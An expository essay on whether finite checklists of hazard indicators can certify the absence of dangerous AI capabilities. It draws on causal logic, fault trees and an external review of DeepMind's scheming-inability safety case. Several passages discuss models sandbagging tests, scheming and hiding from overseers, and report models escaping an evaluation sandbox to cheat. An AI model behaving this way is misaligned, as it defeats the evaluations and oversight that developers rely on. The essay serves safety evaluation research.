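# Whether finite checklists of hazard indicators can certify the absence of dangerous AI capabilities

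## What does it mean to certify that a dangerous capability is absent?

Dangerous-capability evaluations test AI models for abilities that could lead to severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or giving usable help with a biological weapon. Companies that build large models run these tests before release, government institutes run their own, and the results inform decisions on whether to release a model and with what restrictions. If a test brings out the dangerous behaviour, the next step is fairly clear, but a negative result is harder to interpret. An evaluator who certifies absence concludes from finding nothing that the model lacks the capability, and somebody then releases the model on the basis of that conclusion.

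A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that, if used, would be enough to cause or materially enable severe harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of extreme harm. As a rule of thumb, it proposes treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for harm on that scale, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its makers' intentions. That assumption sets aside propensity, a system's tendency to use an ability in a given way. A model that can write working attack code but refuses nearly every request for it still has the ability, and anyone who gets around the refusals can use it.

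Later definitions also separate capability from realised harm. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, defines a dangerous capability as how far a model could advance an adversary along a path to misuse. Realised harm also depends on the user's intent, the setting and any filter on the model's output. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno calls a skill dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm", so an impressive skill does not qualify by itself.

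### From a threat to a verdict

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would let someone with general technical skills but no security training attack the computers that control a country's power or water supply. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through a case of this kind.

Goemans and colleagues begin with a threat model, which describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and with which abilities. In theirs, a technical non-expert attacks critical national infrastructure by finding and exploiting software flaws. The worry is that the AI system raises this person to the next tier of skill, a "cybersecurity apprentice". Since attackers, methods and targets combine in many ways, they advise developers to evaluate at least the easiest attacks. They reason that if a model cannot help with those, it is unlikely to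 be a serious concern elsewhere.

This shortcut assumes that a model's abilities rise more or less together, and Musheno's primer gives a reason for caution. He compares each attacker's resources to a ladder with some rungs already in place, such as money, expertise or access, and describes AI as supplying some of the missing ones. A model whose abilities are too uneven to supply the many rungs a novice lacks could still supply the one rung a well-equipped team may be missing.

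The evaluator uses the threat model to list the abilities the attack requires. In the example, these are finding a flaw and exploiting it. The evaluator then needs an indicator for each ability, which is an observable property or test score that is a sign the ability is present. The battery is the finite set of indicators and tests that the evaluator runs.

Evaluators can't let a model attack a real power grid, so most tests use a proxy task, a safe or inexpensive task that stands in for the dangerous one. In cybersecurity the usual proxy is the capture-the-flag challenge. The evaluator hides a string of characters in a practice system, and the model succeeds if it breaks in and retrieves the string, so grading is automatic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test made up of 50 capture-the-flag challenges from Irregular, a security-evaluation firm. The threat this test stands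 in for includes a severe attack on critical infrastructure that causes casualties or catastrophic economic loss.

How well a proxy predicts the real task is an empirical question. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that researchers measure how similar tasks are, and extend findings from a proxy to a more distant task only once the proxy predicts results on similar tasks well. It suggests a threshold of an out-of-sample R² above 0.25. A proxy that barely met this threshold would leave about three quarters of the variation in results on those similar tasks unexplained.

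The evaluator then sets a threshold, the score at which the ability will be treated as present. Goemans and colleagues would set it by experiment. Non-experts and apprentices would attempt the same challenges with only internet search, and the evaluator would then check whether the model lifts non-experts to the apprentices' level. They concede that volunteers in a study may not share a real attacker's motives or constraints. Thresholds can also be relative. A "Limited" rating in the *Beam Model Technical Report* means that the model does not materially shift the balance between attack and defence, or materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). A model with real offensive skill could still receive that rating if freely available models have as much.

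Then the evaluator runs the tests. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort to get a model to show the most it can do, using prompts, tools or further training. How much elicitation is appropriate depends on the threat model. Goemans and colleagues think limited elicitation may be enough if the attacker is unsophisticated. If the attacker is sophisticated, they want evaluators to keep refining prompts, software tools and training data until returns diminish.

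The decision comes last. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe the workflow that developers' safety plans share: identify the threats, design proxy tasks, try to get the model to do them, and hold back release or further training if it succeeds. They point out that under these plans developers also make an unstated assumption that a model probably lacks the dangerous capability and is safe to deploy if evaluators cannot get it to do well on the proxy tasks.

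A safety case can make that rule explicit. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and nuclear power, aviation and the railways have long used them. *Safety Cases* (2024) sorts the arguments available for AI into four families: inability (the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting), control (it could not do so given the safeguards around it), trustworthiness (it would behave well even though it could do harm) and deference (credible AI advisers judge it safe). Only an inability argument requires the capability to be absent. It is also the simplest, and Goemans and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers were largely relying on it, explicitly or implicitly.

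### Two published lists

The result of this procedure depends heavily on the list of abilities, and two lists from 2023 show how different such lists can be. Shevlane and colleagues named nine dangerous capabilities for evaluators to look for: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (for instance, the model can tell whether it is under test), and self-proliferation (it can break out of its environment and run copies of itself elsewhere). They called the list "non-exhaustive" and knowingly left out generally useful skills such as browsing the internet and understanding text, though an assistant in the infrastructure attack would need both. They added that the worst scenarios would combine several of the nine, and that a user, a hired helper or another AI system can sometimes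 supply an ability the model lacks.

*AI Systems of Concern* (Matteucci, Avin and colleagues, 2023) also lists nine indicators, hardly any of which are abilities. They are: computing power, "load" (the size of the model, such as its number of parameters), software, physical components, time, the degree of human supervision, data, behaviour, and interpretability. The paper is concerned with "Property X", its label for a cluster of traits comprising agent-like behaviour, strategic awareness and long-range planning. Because testing for Property X directly would be costly and intrusive, the paper proposes that regulators use the indicators to pick out the few highly capable systems that deserve such a test.

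The table therefore selects systems for closer inspection. A system that triggers none of the indicators avoids that inspection, but it has not been shown to be harmless. Matteucci and colleagues mention research that might produce highly sophisticated systems without large computing power, and they expected regulators to keep adapting and expanding the indicators. They also acknowledged that Property X had no agreed definition and that nobody could yet measure it directly. Neither group claimed that its list was complete or proposed that regulators treat the absence of indicators as proof of safety.

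### What "absent" can mean

Suppose the infrastructure battery has 50 challenges and the model fails them all. An evaluator who writes "the capability is absent" might mean any of three things.

The weakest claim is a *not-seen claim*, that the model solved none of the 50 tasks in these runs. This is a record of what happened, and it is true if the evaluator logged the runs honestly.

A *bounded-rate claim* goes further. It holds that on tasks of this kind, with these tools and prompts, the model succeeds less often than some stated rate. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring abilities between models, has a formal definition that suits it. A capability is present in a model $M$ if

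$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P}\,[\,m(M; q, p)\,] \;\geq\; \tau,$$

where $q$ is a task from a distribution $Q$, $p$ a prompt from a distribution $P$, $m$ a score and $\tau$ a baseline. The average also has to stay significantly above the baseline and survive small changes of wording. On this definition, whether a model has a capability depends on the tasks and prompts over which someone takes the average.

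An *inability claim* removes the dependence on the evaluator's own prompts. It holds that no elicitation within the attacker's reach would bring the model up to the baseline:

$$\max_{e \in E}\; \mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q}\,[\,m(M_e; q)\,] \;<\; \tau,$$

where $E$ is the set of feasible elicitations and $M_e$ is the model under one of them. The change from an average to a maximum matters a great deal. Imagine 100 prompts, of which one makes the model solve every challenge and the other 99 get nothing. The average success rate is 1 percent, and with a baseline of 5 percent the bounded-rate claim comes out true. An attacker who knows the one good prompt succeeds every time.

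A decision to release a model usually requires the inability claim, because users do not work under the evaluator's conditions. They have more time and may have techniques invented after the tests. If the weights are open, a mistake is also permanent, since the developer cannot recall the copies. A bounded-rate claim can be enough where the developer controls the conditions of use, for example by offering the model only through a monitored service, but then the case for safety depends partly on those controls. Barnett and Thiergart see a practical advantage for evaluators when the concern is misuse by outsiders. Evaluators can test versions that lack safety training and can fine-tune them (train them further on chosen examples), while the public gets only monitored access. If the evaluators still cannot elicit the capability, that is stronger evidence that the public cannot either.

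However, the set $E$ needs a limit. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls an ability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model would need explicit training to acquire it. Someone who has downloaded a model can train it, so an attacker may easily be able to give it an ability that is absent by this definition. A claim of inability therefore means little until the evaluator states how much data, money and training it allows for.

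### Successes and failures

One success is enough to show that a model can do something, but showing that it cannot means ruling out every feasible method, and a failed test covers only the method that was tried. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of AI safety evaluation, treats it as a fundamental limit of the field that tests can confirm a capability but cannot conclusively prove its absence. Its example is GPT-4, which appeared unable to play Minecraft until researchers gave it suitable supporting software. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly improved its performance. In both cases, it would have been wrong to conclude from the earlier failures that the model lacked the capability.

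Single failures can also have more mundane causes. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable text generation, ambiguous wording and errors in reading the model's answer, and calls one failed item "an observation rather than a diagnosis".

Successes need checking as well, because a model may have seen the answer in training or may have cheated. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to CSIS, they obtained information there that helped them cheat on the evaluation. A score obtained that way is poor evidence of skill at the assigned challenges, though the break-in itself was far better evidence of offensive ability than the challenges could have given. Even a genuine success on a proxy task shows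 only that the model can do that task. Despite these reservations, a success is still better evidence that a capability is present than a failure is that it is absent, and this affects what evaluators can report. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes current tests as "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour".

Failures are still evidence. They can support a conclusion of absence if enough else is true, and Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers state and justify what else they are assuming. Where the justification is missing, they would allow no inference about the model's capabilities beyond the specific tests. For existing models they name coverage of threats, validity of proxies and adequacy of elicitation, and they describe their own list as incomplete. With the logical and statistical steps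 added, the move from negative results to absence needs these premises:

1. The harm cannot come about unless the listed factors are all present. Knowing that the factors together would be enough for the harm does not establish this.
2. The list covers every route to the harm. This is the completeness premise.
3. The evaluator ran enough tests that a real ability would very probably have shown itself.
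4. The inputs that the evaluator tried are a fair guide to the inputs that nobody tried.
5. A model with the dangerous capability would have passed the proxy tasks. For this to hold, the real attack must require the skill that the proxy measures, the elicitation must have brought out the model's best, and the model must not have been sandbagging, that is, deliberately underperforming. An outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme (to pursue hidden aims against its overseers) found the step from test results to absence unjustified, partly on this ground: according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), even a modest grasp of its own strategic position would make a model able to fail such tests on purpose, and give it a reason to.

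## If the listed hazard factors are not all present, does it follow that the danger is absent?

Suppose an evaluator has listed the abilities that would together let a model help a novice attack a power grid, and the model lacks one of them. The model may still be able to help in some other way. Ruling this out depends on the first of the five premises above, that the attack requires every listed ability.

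This is a gap in the logic, so better tests do not close it. To separate it from measurement error, suppose the evaluator knows for certain which of the listed factors a model has.

### Sufficient and necessary conditions

A condition is sufficient for an outcome if the outcome always occurs when the condition holds, and necessary if the outcome never occurs without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of whales and mammals. Every whale is a mammal, so being a whale is sufficient for being a mammal, and being a mammal is necessary for being a whale. But a creature that is not a whale, such as a dog, may still be a mammal.

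Let $S$ mean that a model has every listed hazard factor, and let $D$ mean that it has the dangerous capability. If the factors are together enough for the capability, then

$$S \Rightarrow D.$$

If every model with all the listed factors has the dangerous capability ($S \Rightarrow D$), then a model without the capability lacks at least one factor ($\neg D \Rightarrow \neg S$). But a model that lacks a factor may still have the capability. Concluding that it doesn't ($\neg S \Rightarrow \neg D$) is a mistake called denying the antecedent, which means denying the "if" part of a conditional and inferring that the "then" part is false too. To make the argument valid, the evaluator would need the converse premise that every dangerous model has every listed factor ($D \Rightarrow S$).

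The listed factors are together sufficient for danger. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright pointed out that if a condition is sufficient for an outcome, then the absence of the condition is necessary for the absence of the outcome. Every safe model must therefore lack at least one of the listed factors, but many dangerous models may lack one too.

Ordinary speech makes necessary and sufficient conditions easy to confuse. People say "nothing but X will do" when they mean that X is necessary, but Mackie (1965) observes in *Causes and Conditions* that the phrase literally means only that nothing other than X is sufficient.

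### Several routes to one outcome

The philosopher John Mackie tried to work out what people mean when they call one event the cause of another. In his main example, experts conclude that a short-circuit caused a house fire. The short-circuit was not necessary for a fire, because an overturned oil stove could also have started one. It was not sufficient either, because there would have been no fire without inflammable material nearby, or with a good sprinkler in the right place.

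Mackie argues that the short-circuit belonged to a set of conditions, including the inflammable material and the absence of a sprinkler, that together guaranteed the fire. This set is a minimal sufficient condition, meaning that it guarantees the outcome but would not if any member were removed. Other sets, such as one that included the oil stove, would also have guaranteed a fire. Mackie therefore describes a typical cause as "an insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient". Philosophers call this an INUS condition, from the initials of the key words.

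If $S_1, S_2, \ldots, S_n$ are all the minimal sufficient conditions for an outcome $P$, the full condition for $P$ is

$$P \iff S_1 \lor S_2 \lor \cdots \lor S_n,$$

where $\lor$ means "or" and each $S_i$ is a group of factors joined by "and". Mackie adds a proviso. The formula gives a necessary condition only if $P$ never happens without some sufficient condition behind it.

Kenneth Rothman introduced a model with the same structure into epidemiology in 1976. His "sufficient cause" is a complete mechanism that produces a disease, and its "component causes" are the parts of that mechanism. *Educational note*, a guide to types of causes, uses heart attacks as an example. In a younger woman, the component causes may include smoking and oral contraceptives, while in an older man other factors may cause a heart attack without either of these.

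Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, use invented rates of head and neck cancer that show how risk can remain when a listed factor is missing. Among people who both smoke and drink, there are 12 cases per 100,000 person-years (one person-year is one person observed for one year). The rate is 4 among smokers who do not drink, 3 among drinkers who do not smoke, and 1 among people who do neither. A doctor who declared patients safe unless they had both habits would clear the non-drinking smokers, whose rate is four times that of people with neither habit. People with neither habit also get some cancers, through mechanisms that involve neither smoking nor drinking.

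The same mistake is possible with an indicator that plays no part in causing the outcome. In *Boolean Difference-Making*, Baumgartner and Falk imagine a city supplied by a wind farm and a nuclear plant. The city has power if the wind farm is running and there is wind, or if the nuclear plant is running. An alarm sounds whenever either station is out of operation. A silent alarm therefore guarantees that the city has power, even though the alarm does not cause it. But a ringing alarm does not show that the city is without power, because the alarm rings in six of the eight possible combinations of the two stations and the wind, and the city has power in three of those six.

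Mackie also points out that the experts can establish that the short-circuit caused this fire without being able to list every other way the house could have burned. He calls such knowledge "gappy". Rothman and Greenland go further for biology, where they think most, and sometimes all, of the components of a sufficient cause are unknown. Evaluators who demonstrate that a model with certain abilities can carry out an attack also have gappy knowledge, because they have identified one route without learning how many others there are.

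Philosophers still disagree about whether analyses like Mackie's can define causation. De Souter (2025), in *A reductive INUS theory of causation*, argues that even the strictest recent version, Baumgartner and Falk's, sometimes fails to pick out a single causal structure from the observed regularities, and proposes a further criterion to fix this. The objection to the checklist argument requires only that an outcome can have more than one minimal sufficient condition, so it does not depend on that dispute.

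These theories also treat causes as deterministic, meaning that the same causes always have the same effects. The checklist argument would be no stronger if a complete set of hazard factors only made danger likely, because a high probability of danger when all the factors are present does not limit the probability of danger when one is missing.

### Two examples with numbers

Imagine that a model can help with an attack on a power grid by two routes. On one of them it finds a software flaw ($A$), writes code to exploit it ($B$) and adapts when the defenders respond ($C$). On the other it writes messages that trick an employee into revealing a password ($E$) and guides the user through the control system ($F$). A model is dangerous if it has all the abilities for at least one route:

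$$D \iff (A \land B \land C) \lor (E \land F),$$

where $\land$ means "and". Suppose that each ability is present in half of all models, independently of the others. There are then 32 equally likely combinations. Four of them contain $A$, $B$ and $C$, eight contain $E$ and $F$, and one contains all five abilities and so appears in both counts. That makes 11 dangerous combinations, and the risk before any test is 11/32, or 34 percent.

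Suppose the evaluator's list contains only $A$, $B$ and $C$, and the evaluator clears any model that lacks at least one of them. This rule clears 28 combinations, of which 7 are dangerous because they contain $E$ and $F$. The risk among cleared models is therefore 7/28, or 25 percent, and the rule misses 7 of the 11 dangerous combinations.

A longer list would not help if the evaluator kept the same rule, because each added ability is one more that a model can lack, which makes it easier to pass. Suppose the evaluator discovers the password route and adds $E$ and $F$, so that the list contains every relevant ability. Only one combination has all five. The rule clears the other 31, including 10 of the 11 dangerous combinations, so the risk among cleared models rises to 32 percent.

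In the second example, the attack requires all five skills, but the attackers can supply any two of them by learning or hiring. The model therefore needs only three, and any three will do, so no particular skill has to be present. Of the 32 possible combinations of skills, 16 contain at least three and are dangerous, and 15 of those 16 lack the full set. If the evaluator learns only that a model lacks at least one of the five skills, the risk falls from 50 percent to 15/31, or 48 percent.

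Knowing which skills are missing is more useful. If the evaluator knows that one named skill is absent, the model is dangerous only if it has at least three of the other four, and the risk is 5/16, or 31 percent. With two named skills absent, the model must have all three that remain to be dangerous, and the risk is 12.5 percent. With three absent, the risk is zero. An evaluator who reports only that "the full set of hazard factors was not found" leaves out most of this information.

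### What would certify absence

A valid certificate has to show that no route is complete. For the power grid example, the rules of logic turn the condition for danger into a condition for its absence:

$$\neg D \iff (\neg A \lor \neg B \lor \neg C) \land (\neg E \lor \neg F).$$

The evaluator must find at least one missing ability on the software route and at least one on the password route. $A$ and $E$ are one of six pairs that would meet this requirement. Showing that $A$, $B$ and $C$ are all absent would not be enough, because all three belong to the same route.

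In general, the absence of a set of factors certifies that the danger is absent if every minimal sufficient condition includes at least one of those factors. In the second example, any three of the five skills form a minimal sufficient condition, so there are ten such conditions. If only two skills are absent, the remaining three still meet one of these conditions, so certification requires three absences.

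Safety engineers already use this rule. They draw a fault tree, a diagram of how combinations of basic failures lead to an accident, which they call the top event. Vatn (2011), in *Finding minimal cut sets in combined event- and fault tree systems*, defines a cut set as a set of basic events that together ensure the top event, and calls it minimal if removing any event would stop it from being a cut set. PTC's *Qualitative Analysis*, a manual for fault-tree software, defines the counterpart, a path set, as a set of events such that the top event cannot occur if none of them occurs. In the power grid example, $\{A, E\}$ is a path set. A checklist for ruling out danger is therefore better built from a path set than from a cut set, which is suited to confirming danger.

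The absence of a hazard is easiest to certify when every route to it includes the same factor. Mackie's example is yellow fever. The virus is not sufficient for the disease, because some people are immune, but it is part of every sufficient condition, so a person who has never had the virus in the bloodstream cannot have yellow fever. *Causal models in epidemiology* makes the same point about smallpox, and describes diseases with such a clear-cut necessary cause as exceptions. If an AI hazard had a necessary factor, an evaluator could test for that factor alone. Whether any AI hazard has one is an empirical question.

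Sometimes the absence of a listed factor is itself one of the conditions that lead to harm. In Mackie's example, the fire required the absence of a sprinkler. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* lists five ways for a person to develop a hypothetical disease. One requires exposure to $E$ and a factor $U_1$, while another requires a factor $U_6$ and no exposure to $E$. A person who is not exposed to $E$ therefore cannot develop the disease in the first way but meets one of the conditions for the second.

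Mackie discusses a criminal case with the same form. Smith and Jones commit a crime, but if they had not, the head of their organisation would have sent other members to do it. For hazards with this structure, the absence of one factor can trigger another route to harm, so an evaluator cannot count every missing factor as evidence of safety. A route is blocked if one of its requirements is not met. If that requirement is the absence of a safeguard, the evaluator has to show that the safeguard is present.

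The rule also depends on knowing all the routes. Suppose the power grid example has a third, unlisted route that needs abilities $G$ and $H$. The evaluator finds that $A$ and $E$ are absent and correctly concludes that both listed routes are broken. If $G$ and $H$ are independent of each other and of the other abilities, and each is present in half of all models, the remaining risk is 25 percent, but the risk stated in the certificate is zero.

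The unlisted item can also be a substitute for a single listed factor. Mackie notes that a factor may be indispensable to its own set even though another factor could take its place. If an unlisted ability $K$ can replace $A$, a model without $A$ and $E$ is still dangerous whenever it has $K$, $B$ and $C$, which happens in one case in eight. The substitute may even come from outside the model, for instance from a hired helper.

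Mackie wrote that an investigator reasoning by elimination must assume that the range of possibly relevant factors is restricted in some way. For a hazard checklist, this assumption is the completeness premise, which holds that the list includes every relevant factor.

Any such assumption also holds only relative to what Mackie calls a causal field, the background an investigator treats as fixed. The virus is part of the answer to what causes influenza in human beings, but it is part of the background when the question is why only some people exposed to it fall ill. Suppose an evaluator studies a model without internet access and finds that it could help an attacker only by recalling technical details from its training. Within that field, recall is a necessary factor. Once somebody connects the model to a search engine, recall may no longer be necessary, and a certificate based on the absence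 of recall would no longer be reliable, even though the model itself had not changed.

### What correlation adds

If the factors are independent, the absence of one lowers the risk only by blocking the routes that need it. In the first example, learning that $A$ is absent reduces the risk from 34 to 25 percent. Learning that $B$ and $C$ are also absent reduces it no further, because the software route is already blocked and the evaluator has learned nothing about the password route.

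Real evaluators probably treat the factors as correlated. If a model fails badly at finding software flaws, they are likely to suspect that it is weak at other demanding tasks too. Suppose half of all models are strong and half are weak. A strong model has each ability with probability 0.9 and a weak one with probability 0.1, and within each kind the abilities are independent. Each ability is still present in half of all models, but the abilities now tend to occur together, and the risk before any test is 48 percent.

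If the evaluator now finds that $A$ is absent, the chance that the model is strong drops from 50 to 10 percent. The risk that remains comes from $E$ and $F$:

$$P(D \mid \neg A) = 0.1 \times 0.9^2 + 0.9 \times 0.1^2 = 0.09.$$

One absence has lowered the risk from 48 to 9 percent. The table compares the two cases for different findings.

| What the evaluator learns | Risk if factors are independent | Risk if factors are correlated |
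|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 34% | 48% |
| $A$, $B$ and $C$ are not all present | 25% | 18% |
| $A$ is absent | 25% | 9% |
| $A$, $B$ and $C$ are all absent | 25% | 1% |
| $A$ and $E$ are absent | 0% | 0% |

A checklist can therefore inform an evaluator through necessity, when the absence of listed factors blocks routes to the danger, or through correlation, when it suggests that other factors are absent too. The bottom row depends only on necessity, so it is the same in both columns. In the row above it, the columns differ almost entirely because of correlation, since the absence of $A$, $B$ and $C$ does not block the password route.

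Correlation between factors can give some protection against routes that nobody listed. With the hidden route through $G$ and $H$ added, the risk after finding $A$ and $E$ absent was 25 percent for independent factors. If $G$ and $H$ follow the same pattern of strong and weak models, the risk is only 2 percent. This is the best defence of an incomplete checklist. But an evaluator who relies on it is arguing that models which fail these tests are usually weak in general, not that the danger is impossible without the listed factors. That argument needs evidence about how abilities occur together in real models.

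$A$ may also be negatively correlated with $E$ and $F$. Suppose that $B$ and $C$ are independent coin-flips as before, but that there are two equally common kinds of model. One kind has $A$ with probability 0.9 and each of $E$ and $F$ with probability 0.1. The other has $A$ with probability 0.1 and each of $E$ and $F$ with probability 0.9. The risk before testing is 52 percent. If the evaluator finds that $A$ is absent, the model is probably the kind that tends to have $E$ and $F$, so the risk rises to 73 percent, even though $A$ itself can only contribute to danger.

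A correlation can also stop being informative when somebody acts on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) describes how two effects of a common cause can go together regularly although neither produces the other. In the example of strong and weak models, general strength is the common cause, and the absence of $A$ is informative because weak models usually lack it. But suppose the developer removes $A$ from every model, perhaps by filtering the training data, and leaves the other abilities intact. The absence of $A$ is then no sign of weakness. The risk is the average chance of having both $E$ and $F$ over the two kinds of model:

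$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9^2 + 0.1^2) = 0.41.$$

The removal lowered the risk from 48 to 41 percent by blocking the cases that depended on the software route. An evaluator who still interprets the absence of $A$ as they would in an untreated model will estimate the risk at 9 percent.

The Stanford entry on necessary and sufficient conditions gives an everyday example of this difference. Solange's presence at a seminar may be a reason why the seminar is good, because her contributions are always insightful. Or it may only be a reason for thinking the seminar is good, because she has a knack for choosing good ones. In the second case, keeping her away would not make the seminar worse.

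Even when nobody interferes with the factors, the value of a negative result changes from one population to another. Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025), in *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, study this for medical markers, such as the BRCA1 mutation as a sign of breast cancer risk. In their model, $T$ is the marker, $V$ stands for all the alternative causes, and $U$ for causes that every case requires:

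$$D \iff (T \lor V) \land U.$$

The disease requires $U$, even in people with the marker. A person without the marker can still develop it through $U$ and $V$ together. If the three factors are independent, the risk after a negative marker result is the probability of $U$ multiplied by the probability of $V$.

In one numerical example, the marker is present in 25 percent of a population, the universal causes in 75 percent and the alternative causes in 50 percent. Testing negative for the marker lowers a person's risk from 47 percent to 37.5 percent. In a second population, the three figures are about 33, 80 and 67 percent, and a negative result lowers the risk from 62 percent to 53 percent. People who test negative in the second population are therefore at greater risk than untested people in the first, though the disease mechanism is the same in both. Rothman and Greenland state the general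 principle that the strength of a factor's effect depends on how common its causal partners are in the population at the time.

For AI models, the equivalent change of population could be a new generation of models or better tools for their users. If the alternative routes have become more common since the evaluator worked out what a negative result means, a negative result on the same checklist will leave a higher risk than before.

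## Can a list of hazard factors be shown to be complete?

An evaluator who finds that every listed route to a harm is blocked must still show that no unlisted route exists. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) set out what this would take for scheming, and they argue that the same assumptions apply to every inability argument.

They describe capability testing using a graph in which each node is an ability and the arrows show which abilities depend on others. The evaluator designs tasks for the nodes, uses the results to estimate how likely the model is to have each ability, and combines these estimates into a probability for the dangerous capability at the top. In practice, evaluators rarely draw the graph.

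On this account, the completeness premise requires the graph to contain every ability that could let the system cause harm in the setting in question. It also requires tasks that cover every node, unless the evaluator has good reason to believe that low scores on the existing tasks predict low scores on the missing ones. Adding missing tasks mostly takes time and money, since the evaluator can see from the graph which nodes lack one. A missing node is much harder to deal with because the graph doesn't show that it is missing.

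Balesni and colleagues recommend heavy investment in threat modelling, a diverse group of experts and regular updates, but they say there is "no agreed upon procedure to ensure completeness", because the space of harmful abilities is vast and models may acquire abilities that nobody considered. Consulting more experts makes the search more thorough, but the evaluator still can't tell when it is complete.

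Comparing independent lists gives a rough estimate of how many items are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population, by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. Suppose one team lists 12 routes to an attack, a second team lists 10, and 8 routes are on both lists. The first team found 8 of the second team's 10 routes, which suggests that its 12 routes are about 80 percent of the total, or about 15. The two lists together contain 14 routes, so about one is missing. But this assumes that the teams work independently and that all routes are equally easy to think of. People with similar training tend to overlook the same things, so their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

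### The DeepMind safety case

Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro depends on a list of only two abilities. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, would need both to cause severe harm. The first is stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, so that overseers do not notice what the model is doing. The second is at least basic situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about itself and its deployment and being able to use them. DeepMind then argued from test results that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

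With $H$ for the ability to cause severe harm, $T$ for top human-level stealth and $A$ for basic situational awareness, the argument is

$$H \Rightarrow (T \land A), \qquad \neg T \lor \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H.$$

This is valid because DeepMind claimed outright that both abilities are necessary, which amounts to claiming that every route to severe harm requires both. That claim is a completeness premise, and it needs its own evidence.

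In April 2026 six outside reviewers published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The review took roughly four person-months, with each reviewer working about a day a week for three months. They first read the safety case separately to avoid groupthink, then divided up the work of checking its logic, searching for counterexamples, reading the cited literature and weighing the test results. They also wrote their own account of how an internally deployed model could cause severe harm.

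DeepMind clarified the intended main claim before the project and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers had little contact with the company. To counter the developer's confirmation bias, they set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy. They applied the standards appropriate to a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make one.

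### Do accidents count as counterexamples?

DeepMind based the need for stealth on a comparison with human staff, starting from the premise that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". If ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled human saboteurs, a model under similar oversight would need to match their skill.

The reviewers responded by citing two incidents. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, causing losses of more than $460 million. Neither incident required concealment. The reviewers thought the important factors were access to a privileged operational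 pathway and the failure of ordinary controls.

The safety case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Only CrowdStrike meets this standard, because Knight Capital lost less than $500 million. DeepMind could argue that neither case qualifies, since it had described severe harms in another paper as incidents that "significantly harm humanity".

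A more serious difficulty is that both incidents were accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument concerns a model that pursues goals of its own. The premise about staff does not mention intent, so if it is read literally, the CrowdStrike incident refutes it under the reviewers' definition of severe harm. But the argument could rely on a narrower premise, that people who *want* to cause severe harm cannot do so under ordinary oversight unless they are exceptionally good at hiding it. An accident does not directly contradict this. Software companies make huge numbers of changes, and a very few are disastrous. One getting through does not show that a saboteur could have produced it on purpose without arousing suspicion.

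The accidents still weaken the narrower premise because they show that a single change can pass ordinary checks and do enormous damage. A saboteur who knew of such a change would only have to make it look like routine work, which may take far less than top human-level stealth. Knowing the system well enough to find the change would probably be harder, and that technical knowledge is not one of DeepMind's two abilities.

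The reviewers mention a third case only briefly, though it is a closer match. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion, well above the reviewers' threshold, after one of its traders deliberately hid unauthorised positions, though he was not trying to ruin the bank. The reviewers count the case as a failure of oversight that involved no top-level covert skill. DeepMind could reply that the trader was unusually skilled at concealment. The safety case does not define "top human-level stealth" precisely, so it is hard to say who would be right.

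### The evidence for the two abilities

DeepMind's premise about human staff was supposed to rest on "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short passage that they call an intuitive analogy. The analogy assumes that oversight has prevented severe harm by insiders, that companies will watch AI agents at least as closely as they watch employees, and that agents resemble employees in the ways that matter for oversight.

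For situational awareness, DeepMind cited expert consensus and two works. One, a 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra, describes a model that learns to deceive its overseers. The reviewers agree that it supports the claim that deliberate scheming requires some awareness, but it does not establish how much. The other, by Richard Ngo and colleagues, also discusses failures that need no situational awareness, such as reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how its developers score its behaviour.

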